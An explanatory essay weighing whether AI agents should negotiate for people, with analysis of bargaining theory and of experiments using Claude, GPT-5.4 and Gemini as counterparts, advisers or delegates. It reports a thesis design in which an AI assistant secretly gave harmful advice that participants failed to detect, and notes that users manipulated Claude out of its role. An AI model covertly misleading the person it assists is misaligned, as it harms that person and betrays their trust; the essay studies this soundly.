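# Whether AI should replace human negotiators

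## What it means to hand a negotiation to an AI

In a negotiation, two or more parties who want something from each other settle on terms they can all accept. People negotiate over wages, rents, the price of a used bicycle and the wording of treaties. Those who did not want to bargain in person could always send someone else, such as a lawyer or a broker. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also bargain on someone's behalf, in ordinary sentences. AI systems already haggle over prices, supplier contracts and second-hand goods, and in some cases the software accepts a deal before anyone has reviewed it.

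Research on negotiating software is older than LLMs. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) cites a large comparison from 2006 in which automated agents beat people in some scenarios. Such results depend on how performance is measured, and whether the parties reached a deal is a poor measure.

### A price between 60 and 100

Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for an item and a buyer will pay up to 100. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each should accept. If the terms were any worse, that party would do better with its best alternative to a deal. Negotiation scholars call this alternative a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), a term from the handbook *Getting to Yes* by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton. The range from 60 to 100 is the zone of possible agreement,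 and any price inside it leaves both parties better off than no deal would.

A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with having no deal. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60. These gains always add up to 40, the joint surplus, so the price only determines how the parties split it. If the talks end in an impasse, meaning no deal, neither party gains anything.

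Now let the buyer send an AI agent, an AI system that makes and accepts offers itself, into ten such negotiations. The buyer is the agent's principal, the person or firm for whom it negotiates. Four ways of bargaining give these totals:

| What the buyer's agent does | Deals | Buyer's gain | Sellers' gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every time at 95 | 10 | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Holds out for 75 and closes seven | 7 | 175 | 105 | 280 |
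| Closes seven at 75, gives in at 105 in the other three | 10 | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Closes every time at 105 | 10 | −50 | 450 | 400 |

The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, whatever the deal is worth to either side. The agent that holds out for 75 has an agreement rate of 70%, compared with 100% for the agent that always pays 95, but it earns its buyer three and a half times as much. Always paying 95 would be better for the buyer only if more than eight of the ten negotiations ended without a deal when the agent held out for 75.

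A price of 105 lies outside the zone. An agent that pays it to three stubborn sellers instead of walking away raises its agreement rate from 70% to 100% but costs its principal 15. Joint surplus still rises, because each seller gains 45 while the buyer loses 5. A marketplace operator might reasonably care most about the last column of the table, but a buyer deciding whether to delegate has to look at the buyer's column.

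The buyer's reservation value of 100 can also change while the agent is negotiating. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, warns against treating the alternative as a last resort to consider only when talks fail. It is often a deal with somebody else, and it changes with new information and with what third parties do. If another seller offers the same item at 90, the buyer's reservation value drops to 90, and an agent that keeps closing at 95 leaves the buyer 5 worse off on every deal than buying from that seller would. Sebenius also quotes a rough estimate by the merger lawyer Martin Lipton that bringing in another bidder early is worth about 50 percent, and greater skill at the end of the talks 1 or 2 percent. This is one practitioner's guess about company takeovers, but if it is roughly right, much of a good negotiator's work happens outside the conversation that an AI agent might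 take over.

People quite readily accept deals that are worse than their best alternative. In the experiments of *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, participants chose an option that was worse for them more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A". In one comparison, the Association for Psychological Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No* reports that, on average, around 15% chose the worse option under the neutral label and around 30% under "Agreement". A substantial share of participants in a face-to-face negotiation also accepted a deal worse than their best alternative.

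If a seller needs at least 104 and the buyer can pay at most 100, no price suits both. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation* calls this a negative bargaining range, and a settlement is unlikely unless one side's reservation value changes. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* tested people on a property sale in which misaligned interests made any agreement unwise, and found that teams of two or three were more likely to walk away than individuals. Such exercises seem to be the exception. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) reviewed the tasks researchers use to study impasses and found that they bias negotiators toward agreement. A high agreement rate in a laboratory may therefore be due partly to the exercise, whether the negotiator is a human or an AI.

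### What the price leaves out

Buyers and sellers also have feelings about a negotiation afterwards. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, call these social and emotional consequences subjective value. They asked 103 students, members of the public and practising negotiators what had mattered to them in their own negotiations, and coded the answers into 20 categories. Negotiation theorists then sorted the categories, and four groups emerged: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship.

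One of their reasons for taking such feelings seriously applies to the deal at 95. Outside a classroom exercise, the buyer rarely learns that the seller would have taken 60, and often has little to go on except the price and whether it felt like a good bargain. That feeling can mislead. Curhan and his co-authors cite experiments in which focusing on higher aspirations improved people's results but lowered their satisfaction. A principal who judges an agent by how satisfied they feel with the deal could easily keep the wrong agent.

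Good feelings about one negotiation may also improve economic results in a later one. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, studied two rounds of bargaining. Negotiators with higher subjective value after the first round did better economically in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. Subjective value, unlike economic performance, also predicted who wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again.

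Older research did not have to consider negotiations conducted by an AI agent, where the absent principal has only a transcript to remember the process by and any rapport the counterpart develops is with software. This is probably no loss in a single purchase of a used phone. It could be a real loss when a firm must call the same supplier next month about a late delivery, or when, in an example Sebenius uses, a customer and the sole supplier of a component cannot do without each other.

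### Degrees of handing over

Engineers asked how much control to hand to machines long before anyone asked this about negotiation. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how human control should vary with the degree of automation. Their levels of automation, which later researchers formalised, range from full human control to full machine autonomy.

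The continuum looks roughly like this for the buyer in the example. At one end, the buyer does all the bargaining. A little further along, software lists possible offers or recommends one, say 70. Further still, it sends the offer of 70 once the buyer approves, or sends it unless the buyer objects within the hour. Beyond that, it sends the offer and tells the buyer afterwards. At the far end, it bargains, accepts and pays without consulting or telling the buyer.

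Some steps in handing a negotiation to software are larger than others. A buyer who stops paying attention gets no deal if the software must wait for approval, but gets whatever the software agreed to if it can go ahead unless somebody objects.

Three points on this continuum matter most in practice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), which gave 243 people access to each of them in turn in a bargaining game, calls them adviser, coach and delegate. With an adviser, the AI suggests an offer, say 70, and the buyer sends it, changes it or ignores it. Most chatbots work this way by default. With a coach, the buyer first drafts an offer, say 90, the AI criticises it, and the buyer decides what to send. Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode apply the same pattern to schoolwork. A delegate makes the decisions itself while the person looks on, as in agent products such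 as ChatGPT Agent.

The adviser and coach roles are hybrid arrangements, in which a person and an AI share the work of one side. The delegate role is full delegation if the AI makes and accepts offers without the principal approving anything before the deal is made. *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, sorts AI's roles by who closes the deal. Under "assistance", the AI gathers information, gives advice and plays the opponent in rehearsals. Under "semi-automation", it conducts the negotiation but consults a person before closing, and under "automation" it closes alone. A buyer with a semi-automated agent, for example, writes no offers but still decides whether to commit the money.

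A principal who fully delegates a negotiation can still limit the agent's authority with a mandate, which states limits on price, terms and time. For example, a mandate might allow the agent to buy one item for at most 90 and require it to stop on Friday. The agent could keep to this mandate and still pay 89 to a seller who would have taken 60, and the buyer could not tell this from the mandate. User agency includes setting the agent's aims, but also being able to understand what the agent is doing, to intervene and to refuse.

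### Two meanings of "replacement"

An AI can replace a human negotiator by bargaining on behalf of someone who would otherwise have done it themselves, or by taking the place of the person on the other side. People discussing the subject easily shift between these two meanings.

*When will negotiation agents be able to represent us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) considers computers that negotiate on a user's behalf. *Pilot* (Chawla and Lucas, 2020) instead describes a virtual human that negotiates with a person three times in succession. Psychological research about emotion in bargaining helped shape its behaviour and personality. Pilot won the human-agent challenge at the 2020 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Chawla and Lucas note that most work on negotiating agents at the time still had programs negotiate with each other.

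The same software can represent one party and be the other party's counterpart. When Walmart's negotiating software bargains with a supplier, Walmart has chosen to use it, while the supplier has to decide how to respond to it.

The evidence divides in the same way. An experiment in which many people reach agreements with an AI opponent shows that people will make deals with software, but not whether a buyer using that software would pay 75 or 95. A good result for the side using the agent may also come at the other side's expense. In the table, the sellers' total falls from 350 to 105 when the buyer's agent learns to hold out.

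Some systems serve both parties and so replace neither of them in these senses. *Friend or foe?* (Cummins and Jensen, 2024) describes a 2020 trial in which some buyers and suppliers never met. Each side entered its preferences into a simulated machine, which calculated an outcome and proposed it to both, and the people could accept or amend it. This is closer to mediation, and people still make the decision.

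### Four answers

The first argument for full delegation is that people bargain badly and slowly. According to INSEAD Knowledge, human negotiators suffer from emotion, cognitive bias and ignorance of good practice, and many issues at once overwhelm them. Software feels no fear or desire for revenge, so it can open cooperatively, answer a hostile move in kind, and then return to cooperation. Stern and colleagues add that people cannot do some kinds of bargaining at all, since a market that changes continuously requires continuous negotiation. Baarslag and colleagues expect negotiating computers to "become indispensable" in settings such as the smart grid (an electricity network that adjusts supply and demand by computer) and the Internet of Things (the growing number of connected devices).

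In the trial with the simulated machine, every machine-based negotiation reached a resolution, in 2 to 12 minutes. The teams that talked over Zoom struggled to finish in the allotted time, and the most experienced of them failed to agree. Speed is a real benefit, but a deal reached in two minutes can still be a bad one, such as a price of 95 when the buyer's limit has fallen to 90. These negotiators also had not delegated fully, since they could amend what the machine proposed. The advocates themselves attach conditions to delegation. Baarslag and colleagues say that autonomous negotiation needs accurate representation of the user, a long-term perspective, and the user's trust in order to advance. In the example, accurate representation would mean that the agent has the buyer's limit of 100 and is updated when the limit falls to 90.

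Cummins and Jensen themselves conclude from their work that AI will strengthen negotiators without replacing them, and that "in the end, it is human judgment that counts". Their later experiment tested ChatGPT as an assistant. Teams had up to two hours to prepare and 30 minutes to settle four main issues, with ChatGPT available to both sides, one side or neither. When neither side had it, teams ran out of time or rushed their decisions. When only one side had it, every pair finished, but there was some confusion as the other side tried to keep up with the options ChatGPT produced. The best and fastest results came when both sides used it, but the researchers excluded cases in which an inexperienced side had given up on the tool, which makes the result look better than it was. They call the experiment too narrow for firm conclusions.

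People who want AI only to advise negotiators argue less from such results than from a division of labour. Hale (2025), in *Are AI Negotiators Effective?*, prefers AI as an "augmentative rather than autonomous force", with the software supplying analysis and the person supplying an understanding of the context. He doubts that a system can infer what people intend beyond the data it learned from, or pick up hesitation, old grievances and hints. Another reason to limit AI to advice is responsibility. INSEAD Knowledge asks whether a firm whose AI closes an unprofitable deal could escape its obligations by blaming the AI's mistake. The firm could not use that excuse if a person had made the decision.

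The same article, which dates from early 2025 at the latest, also explains the reasons for limiting delegation. It recommends automated deals for small, repetitive purchases with few issues at stake, where a glitch does little harm and nobody needs to build trust. Limits also guard against opponents, because a counterpart who works out an agent's rules can exploit them. Leaving the final decision to a person may prevent this, though with some loss of efficiency. Zhu and colleagues suggest another limit, a veto window, in which the agent acts but the principal has a set period to stop it. A veto window protects the principal only if somebody checks the deal in time, while a size limit caps the loss even if nobody does.

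The remaining answer is that some negotiations should stay human whatever the AI can do. Hale comes close to this view when he argues that ambiguity, trust and ethical demands set corporate mergers, labour agreements and talks between states apart from automated bidding and customer service. He also wants to keep the human values that make negotiation meaningful. But much of his worry is about ability, which better software could in principle address. The case for keeping a negotiation human however good the software becomes needs a reason unrelated to skill. Research on subjective value could supply one, although it was not about AI. Curhan and colleagues recall O. Henry's story of a poor couple who each sell a treasured possession to buy the other a gift, only to find that the sales have made both gifts useless. As an exchange, this is a failure. An agent negotiating for either of them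 could have prevented it, but the couple would have lost what the sacrifice meant to them.

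## The 95.7% agreement rate when people bargained with an AI

A small experiment at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands tested two of these arrangements, an AI that negotiates alone and an AI that advises. For the master's thesis *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations*, Voo (2025) had 43 people role-play a corporate negotiation using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some bargained directly with the AI, which played a senior human resources (HR) professional. The others bargained with each other in pairs, each with an AI assistant. In each pair, one person's assistant gave sound advice, while the other's seemed just as helpful but gave harmful advice without that person knowing.

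Negotiations in which an AI played the HR professional had the highest agreement rate, 95.7%. The harmful assistant significantly reduced negotiating success. People's conversations with the supportive assistant were 13.5% more efficient than those with the harmful one, but this figure doesn't measure how quickly the two people settled.

Participants who got harmful advice failed to notice the deception, "consistently" according to the thesis's abstract and "often" according to its introduction. This suggests that a human in the loop may not catch an AI's mistakes, even when that person does the bargaining.

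Claude had its own weaknesses, mostly when it negotiated alone. Users could manipulate it, and it did not reliably stick to its role or keep track of time. A language model has no built-in clock and can only use the times given in its input, so a buyer who wants an agent to stop on Friday would be wise to have other software enforce the deadline. The manipulation also makes the 95.7% agreement rate harder to interpret, because the rate would include any deal in which a participant talked Claude into generous terms.

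### What the number can support

A rate of 95.7% fits 22 agreements in 23 negotiations. This is an inference from the percentage, but if each of the 43 participants negotiated once, no other counts would produce that rate. It would leave 20 people, enough for ten pairs, in the other condition.

Twenty-three negotiations, one of which failed, are too few to estimate the agreement rate precisely. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a percentage, gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 99%. The data are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about one in a hundred to one in five. One more impasse would have lowered the agreement rate to 91.3%.

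The bigger problem is that Voo describes no condition in which two people negotiated without AI. In every negotiation between two people, one of them had an assistant working against them. Agreement might have been higher with Claude because Claude closes more deals than a human HR professional would, or because nobody was sabotaging the talks. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it cannot show that AI agrees more often than people do.

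According to the thesis, the replacement AI reached its agreements "primarily through hybrid human-AI solutions", but neither the abstract nor the introduction defines the phrase. It could mean that a person and an AI divided the work, or that the two sides compromised on terms combining their proposals. The second reading seems to fit the design better, since Claude, playing the HR professional, had nobody on its side to share the work with. Conceivably, the case was about AI in the workplace, and the parties agreed to use both staff and software. Until the meaning is clear, the phrase is not evidence that adding a person to an AI's side produces more deals.

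How Voo scored the pairs is also unclear. Two people in the same negotiation either both get a deal or both don't, so their agreement rates must be identical. If the person with the harmful assistant did worse than the other person, the score must have measured something else, such as how much of what each wanted was in the deal. Voo lists agreement rates, negotiation expertise and efficiency as the measures, but does not explain in the abstract or introduction how a shared outcome produced two separate scores.

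Voo used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the results together and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. The test assumes that each result is independent, but the results of two people bargaining with each other are not, because one person's concession is often the other's gain. Treating the two people as members of unrelated groups can count the same event twice.

### People against GPT-5.4

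*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment at the University of Osaka that has the comparison group Voo's lacks. The experiment ran in March 2026 with 78 people, most of them undergraduates, in three groups of 26. People in the first group bargained with each other. People in the second knew they were bargaining with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The third group also faced GPT-5.4, but the points the AI earned could become another participant's pay.

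In each of ten rounds, two players had 100 points to divide. The first player offered the second a share. If the second player refused, that player made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused the counteroffer, the first player made a final offer. A third refusal left both with nothing. With each new stage, the first player's points lost 40% of their value and the second player's lost 60%.

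We can work out what two players who cared only about points would do by starting from the last stage. There, the first player could offer almost nothing and keep nearly 100. At stage two, waiting for those 100 points is worth 60 to the first player, so the second player has to offer 60 and keeps 40. At stage one, waiting for those 40 points is worth only 16 to the second player, so the first player should open with an offer of 16, and the second should take it.

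Almost nobody bargained this way. People offered other people 41.7 points on average and offered the AI 38.2. GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. The rounds ended as follows:

| | People with people | People with AI | People with AI whose earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 130 | 260 | 260 |
| Deal on the first offer | 115 | 222 | 236 |
| Deal at a later stage | 4 | 33 | 24 |
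| No deal | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 91.5% | 98.1% | 100% |

The agreement rate was higher against the AI, but Fu and colleagues did not test that difference. They tested how early the agreements came and found no significant difference between the first two groups. A simple test of the agreement rates would be misleading, because each person played ten rounds and one stubborn player could have caused several of the 11 failures. An experimenter would need about 180 independent negotiations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 91.5% and 98.1%. Both rates fall inside the interval around Voo's 95.7%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but even if they were similar, Voo's 23 negotiations would be too few to distinguish an AI that reaches agreement as often as GPT-5.4 did from one that does so only as often as these pairs of people.

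The first offer led to a deal in 88% of the rounds between people and 85% of the rounds with the AI. The gap opened in the rounds that continued after a refusal, where 11 of 15 between people ended without a deal, compared with 5 of 38 with the AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that the human rounds still open at that point may have been harder to settle.

GPT-5.4's counteroffers probably helped as well. After refusing an offer, it offered the other player 58 points on average, compared with 27 when people refused another person's offer. A player who has just asked for about 60 has little reason to turn down 58. The average of 58 is also close to the recommended stage-two offer of 60 calculated above.

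The AI's mistake was refusing the opening offer. If it then gives away 58 points in a counteroffer, it keeps 42, which are worth about 17 after the delay. In all 20 cases in the second group where GPT-5.4 refused an opening offer, its counteroffer would have earned it less than that offer. Anyone whose money was at stake would have wanted it to accept. People also refused offers to their own disadvantage, in 11 of 15 cases against other people and in all 18 against the AI. They may have been giving up points to punish an unfair offer, but that motive would be of little use to someone whom an AI is representing.

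Whether people did better against the AI than against other people depended on who moved first. People who moved first earned an average of 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against other people. Those who moved second earned slightly less against the AI, 36.7 points compared with 38.0. Because a person could be in either position, anyone choosing between a human and an AI opponent would have wanted to know the rules of the game before the agreement rate.

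The third group comes closest to commerce, where an AI usually bargains for a firm or a person. Fu and colleagues call an offer unfair if it gives the responder less than 50 points. People accepted 86.0% of the AI's unfair opening offers when its earnings went to nobody, and 97.6% when they might go to another participant. The AI's opening offers hardly changed, so most of the difference seems to come from people's greater willingness to accept. However, participants were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, and had to infer that someone else's pay might depend on the AI they were bargaining with. Most understood the rule, but many reported that it had little influence on their decisions.

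The players exchanged only numbers, with no conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone could have talked GPT-5.4 out of its position, as Voo's participants apparently did with an older model.

### Why software may agree so readily

Supply chain experiments suggest that some models are more willing than people to make a deal. In *Talking terms*, a study by Kirshner, Pan and Wu in *Decision Sciences*, LLM agents played suppliers and retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity without knowing how much customers would buy. The researchers compared deals between models with deals between people from an earlier experiment by Davis and Hyndman (2021), so no person bargained with an AI in this study.

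*AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a summary on the website of the warehouse-equipment company Interlake Mecalux, describes agents working in eight groups of six, each with three suppliers and three retailers. Prices and costs changed at random between negotiations. A seminar notice, IÉSEG's *Talking Terms* (2024), already describes two such experiments with GPT assistants as the participants, so at least part of the evidence comes from models that are now well out of date.

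The models bargained much as people do, using simple rules of thumb to decide when to make an offer and when to concede, but they were more inclined to reach agreement. Kirshner and colleagues report greater efficiency for the supply chain as a whole and potentially greater inequality between supplier and retailer. Their abstract gives no percentage for the tendency to agree, so it cannot confirm a figure like Voo's.

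A negotiator can raise its agreement rate by accepting more offers, without being any more persuasive. Suppose ten sellers make final offers of 81, 83 and so on up to 99, and the buyer's limit is 100. A person who resents paying more than 90 accepts five of them, an agreement rate of 50%. An agent that accepts anything below the limit accepts all ten, although no seller has lowered a price and the offer of 99 is worth only 1 to the buyer. To learn whether an AI persuades better than a person, a researcher would have to look at the offers the other side makes to it as well as the offers it accepts.

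Kirshner and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour to the "myopic view that any agreement is better than no agreement". That view is roughly right in a one-off exercise where an impasse pays nothing, but short-sighted when a firm could hold out for a better offer or buy from somebody else. The researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer cooperative replies to negative ones, and a model trained on their ratings may respond the same way when it negotiates. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess. Comparing the same model before and after this kind of training would test it more fairly than comparing models with people.

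Misleading an eager agent about its costs is a crude way to make it tougher. When the researchers led LLM agents to overestimate their costs, suppliers did better, but retailers did worse and the supply chain became less efficient. In the example of the item priced between 60 and 100, a seller might tell its own agent that the lowest acceptable price is 75. The agent would then refuse 70, which may get the seller 80 from a buyer who can afford it but loses the sale to a buyer who can't. A firm that has to mislead its own agent to get good terms has some reason to doubt that the agent understands its interests.

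More recent models also agree nearly all the time, at least with each other. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer had private information about demand, and the two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment. They did so in 98.9% of cases. *TERMS Bench*, which tested 13 agents on price negotiations where the other side's limits are hidden, found that leading models' agreement rates had reached a ceiling, while the surplus they obtained still varied. If every candidate closes almost every deal, the agreement rate doesn't help a firm choose between them. However, instructions to bargain aggressively can bring impasses back.

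A person who negotiates with such a model may still not get a good price. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated with LLM suppliers. The outcomes were mostly similar to those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers, the LLM suppliers got higher wholesale prices. An agent's eagerness to close a deal seems to cost its principal less in some formats than in others.

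### When people know that AI is involved

An agreement rate covers only people who choose to negotiate. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Erlei and co-authors (2022) in which many people preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when that choice cost them money. A firm that replaced its negotiators with software could therefore raise its agreement rate while losing some of its suppliers.

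People who stay in a negotiation with an AI may find it less upsetting. In Osaka, people bargaining with GPT-5.4 reported less anger, disappointment and confusion than people bargaining with each other, and were less likely to report retaliating against unfair offers. But in another study that Fu and colleagues cite, participants who imagined a job negotiation expected less trust and lower subjective value with an AI counterpart than with a human one, and giving the AI an avatar did not remove the difference. The two findings are compatible, since someone can be calm about an unfair offer because they expected nothing better from a machine.

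*Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation* (Bahmani, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, studied what happens when negotiators learn that their opponent has had help from AI. Bahmani varied whether participants heard that their opponent had used AI to train for the negotiation or to assist with it. In the first experiment, people negotiated with each other in a laboratory. The second had a larger online sample, and participants believed they were negotiating with a person when the opponent was in fact an AI following a standard script or set of instructions. Because the opponent's skill did not vary with what participants were told, a difference in results is easier to trace to what they believed.

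Bahmani found that neither gender nor knowing about the opponent's AI had an overall effect on how good the final agreement was for each negotiator. But women tended to get worse results when the experiment drew attention to the opponent's use of AI, while men's results stayed about the same or improved slightly. Bahmani describes the support for this pattern as partial and the results within each group as mixed.

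The dissertation predicted that women and men would respond differently, which makes the pattern more credible than one found afterwards. The proposed causes were stereotype threat for women (the worry that one's performance will confirm a negative belief about one's group) and a perceived threat to masculinity for men, but neither explained the results. With the mechanism unknown and the evidence mixed, it is too early to base a disclosure policy on the finding. If the finding holds up, a firm could gain an advantage over some counterparts just by announcing that it uses AI, even if the AI contributed nothing.

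## An experiment with AI as adviser, coach or delegate

Zhu and colleagues, at Harvard and Google DeepMind, let the negotiators decide how much of the bargaining an AI would do, whereas the researchers in Groningen and Osaka had decided this themselves. They had 243 people trade coloured chips for money in 81 groups of three. Each group played one game with an AI adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order. At every turn, each player could use the AI or act alone. All three roles used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so differences between the games should come mainly from how people and software divided the work.

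### Nine offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game and studied how people play it without AI. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For red, blue and purple chips, the computer draws a separate value for each player between $0.10 and $1.00, so a blue chip may be worth $0.90 to one player and $0.20 to another. Players can see each other's chips and past offers, but not what the chips are worth to the other players.

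The players take turns proposing a trade, for example offering seven red chips for three green ones. The other two decide privately, at the same time, whether to accept. If one accepts, the chips change hands. If both accept, the computer picks one at random, and if neither does, the turn is over. Each player proposes three times, which makes nine offers in a game. Players cannot talk to each other. Their bonus depends on how much the value of their chips has risen by the end.

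The adviser recommended a move, the coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and the delegate made the move for the player. Players could read the delegate's reasons but could not change or stop its moves.

### Why larger trades can help both sides

Suppose Ana values a red chip at $0.40 and a blue one at $0.70, and Ben values them the other way round. Each time Ana trades a red chip for one of Ben's blue chips, both gain $0.30, so swapping three for three gives each of them $0.90 and swapping seven for seven gives each $2.10. They get the larger gain by trading more chips, without either conceding anything. Each player can make only three proposals, so one who trades three chips at a time soon runs out of turns.

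Ana and Ben don't have to trade equal numbers of chips. If Ana gives nine red chips for seven blue ones, she gains $1.30 and Ben gains $3.50. Together they gain $4.80, compared with $4.20 if they trade seven for seven. Every chip that moves to the person who values it more adds $0.30 to the joint surplus, and the exchange ratio determines how they split it.

Large offers are risky, though. Ana doesn't know Ben's values, and if he refuses, she loses one of her three proposals. A large trade can also use up chips she will need later. In one game that Qian and colleagues describe, a player gained $1.80 by trading nine red chips for nine blue, and then had too few red chips left for the next offer, a ten-for-ten trade worth $2.00.

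People playing without AI tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, most often one for one, even though they were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect.

To compare games with different chip values, the researchers divide a group's joint surplus by the most it could have gained. A computer given everyone's values calculates this maximum, subject to no player ending up worse off. We should not expect any group to score 1, because economists have proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee the maximum when values are private and players pursue their own interests. In the four-colour game, groups of people without AI scored 0.537 on average.

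### How good was the agent?

Groups made up entirely of the AI agent scored 0.595 in simulations. Zhu and colleagues call this performance superhuman, though the lead was only 0.058 and came from a single game.

Much of the agent's skill seems to come from its instructions. When Qian and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash simpler instructions, it did worse than people, and about 90% of its offers swapped one chip for one chip. The instructions in the later experiment told the model to avoid very conservative trades, such as one-for-one, and reminded it that it had only three chances to propose. The researchers had already seen what holds players back in this game, and they wrote the prompt to address it. People given the same advice might have traded more boldly without AI, but no group in the experiment got the advice alone.

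Other software plays this game better than a language model. Qian and colleagues also wrote a statistical program that estimates the other players' values from what they accept and refuse, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. It scored 0.73 in the four-colour game when playing against copies of itself, even though they often rejected its offers. A firm might do better to delegate a negotiation this well defined to such a program, but the program would be no use in a negotiation whose rules nobody had written down.

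### What access to the AI changed

Groups did best when they had access to the delegate, although most players said they would rather have something else.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum joint surplus | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.621 |
| Difference from people without AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| p-value | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.033 |
| p-value after correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
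| Share of offers made with the AI | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Share of replies made with the AI | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Players who would choose it again | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. Making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one will look significant by chance, so Zhu and colleagues applied a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by three. This raises the delegate's p-value from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is promising but not established by this test.

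The people without AI were not part of this experiment either. They were 72 people in 24 groups from the earlier study, so any other difference between the two studies could have affected the comparison. Zhu and colleagues say that pay was the same in both, with a base of $10, but Qian and colleagues report a base of $4. The bonuses also differed. The earlier players received their full gain from one of two games, picked at random, while the later players received their average gain over three. An extra dollar earned in a game was therefore worth an average of 50 cents to the earlier players and 33 cents to the later ones. If this mattered, it gave the people without AI more reason to try hard, and the comparison would understate the AI's contribution. Practice may have had the opposite effect, because the later players had a third game. Groups averaged 0.611 in that game, compared with 0.556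 in the first and 0.557 in the second, although this rise could be due to chance.

Comparing the three AI roles with each other avoids the problem, because the same groups played with all three. Scores in the delegate games were 0.078 higher than in the adviser games and 0.058 higher than in the coach games. The standard error of each difference is about 0.03, judging from how much each group's scores varied between its first, second and third games. By this rough calculation, the lead over the adviser is about two and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, and the lead over the coach is just under two, which is borderline.

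### The coach's deals were more frequent and worth less

Ranking the three roles by agreement rate would have given a different order. The coach games had the highest rate, with 51.0% of offers leading to a trade, compared with 48.3% in the delegate games and 44.4% in the adviser games. But the coach games also had the lowest average joint surplus per trade, at 2.824, compared with 3.200 in the delegate games.

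In games with nine offers, groups with the coach made about 4.6 trades worth roughly $13.00 in total, while groups with the delegate made about 4.3 trades worth roughly $13.90. A firm that compared the two by number of trades would have chosen the coach, even though groups with the delegate gained about 90 cents more per game.

### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues think the games turned out differently, even though all three roles used the same model, because people acted as a "human filter" on the AI's ideas and made offers more cautious before they reached the other players. Players could not alter the delegate's moves, but they could choose whether to follow the adviser or coach. They sent the adviser's recommended offer unchanged 70.6% of the time and modified it the rest of the time. After hearing from the coach, they changed a drafted offer only 30.5% of the time, and they stuck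 to their decision to accept or reject somebody else's offer 96% of the time, whatever the coach advised.

The delegate tended to propose large, uneven trades. When another player accepted one, that player usually gained more than from an offer a person had made alone. The player the delegate represented gained slightly less on average, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a concession to get the trade accepted. In the adviser and coach games, they found no comparable difference between offers made with and without the AI.

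Some of the resistance to coaching was probably sensible. In the earlier version of the game, the screen showed players how accepting an offer would change the total value of their chips, so the AI could add little except a guess about whether a better offer would come along. Players may also have left many drafts unchanged because the coach had approved them.

The time limit also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for a turn, and the model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. A player who used the coach had to draft an offer, wait, read the comments, revise and submit, which took 35 to 40 seconds. A player who called the delegate had nothing left to do. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may have led people to make quick moves on their own. They had chosen Gemini 2.5 Flash over the slightly stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro because Pro took more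 than 40 seconds. With a faster model, the adviser and coach might catch up somewhat even if people edited just as much as before.

The value of the accepted trades is a harder problem for the filter explanation. Those that began with the adviser's help had an average joint surplus of 3.201, less than 3% below the 3.290 average for those the delegate proposed. So whatever people did to the adviser's offers, they took little value out of the ones that were accepted.

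Other players accepted 40.3% of offers made with the adviser's help and 45.9% of the delegate's, a larger difference but one that could still be chance. At one point Zhu and colleagues describe these rates as how often players using the AI accepted offers, but the counts add up to the number of offers made, so the rates more likely show how often AI users' own offers were accepted. If people had been making the AI's offers more cautious, one would expect more deals, each worth less. That pattern appears in the coach games but not in the adviser games.

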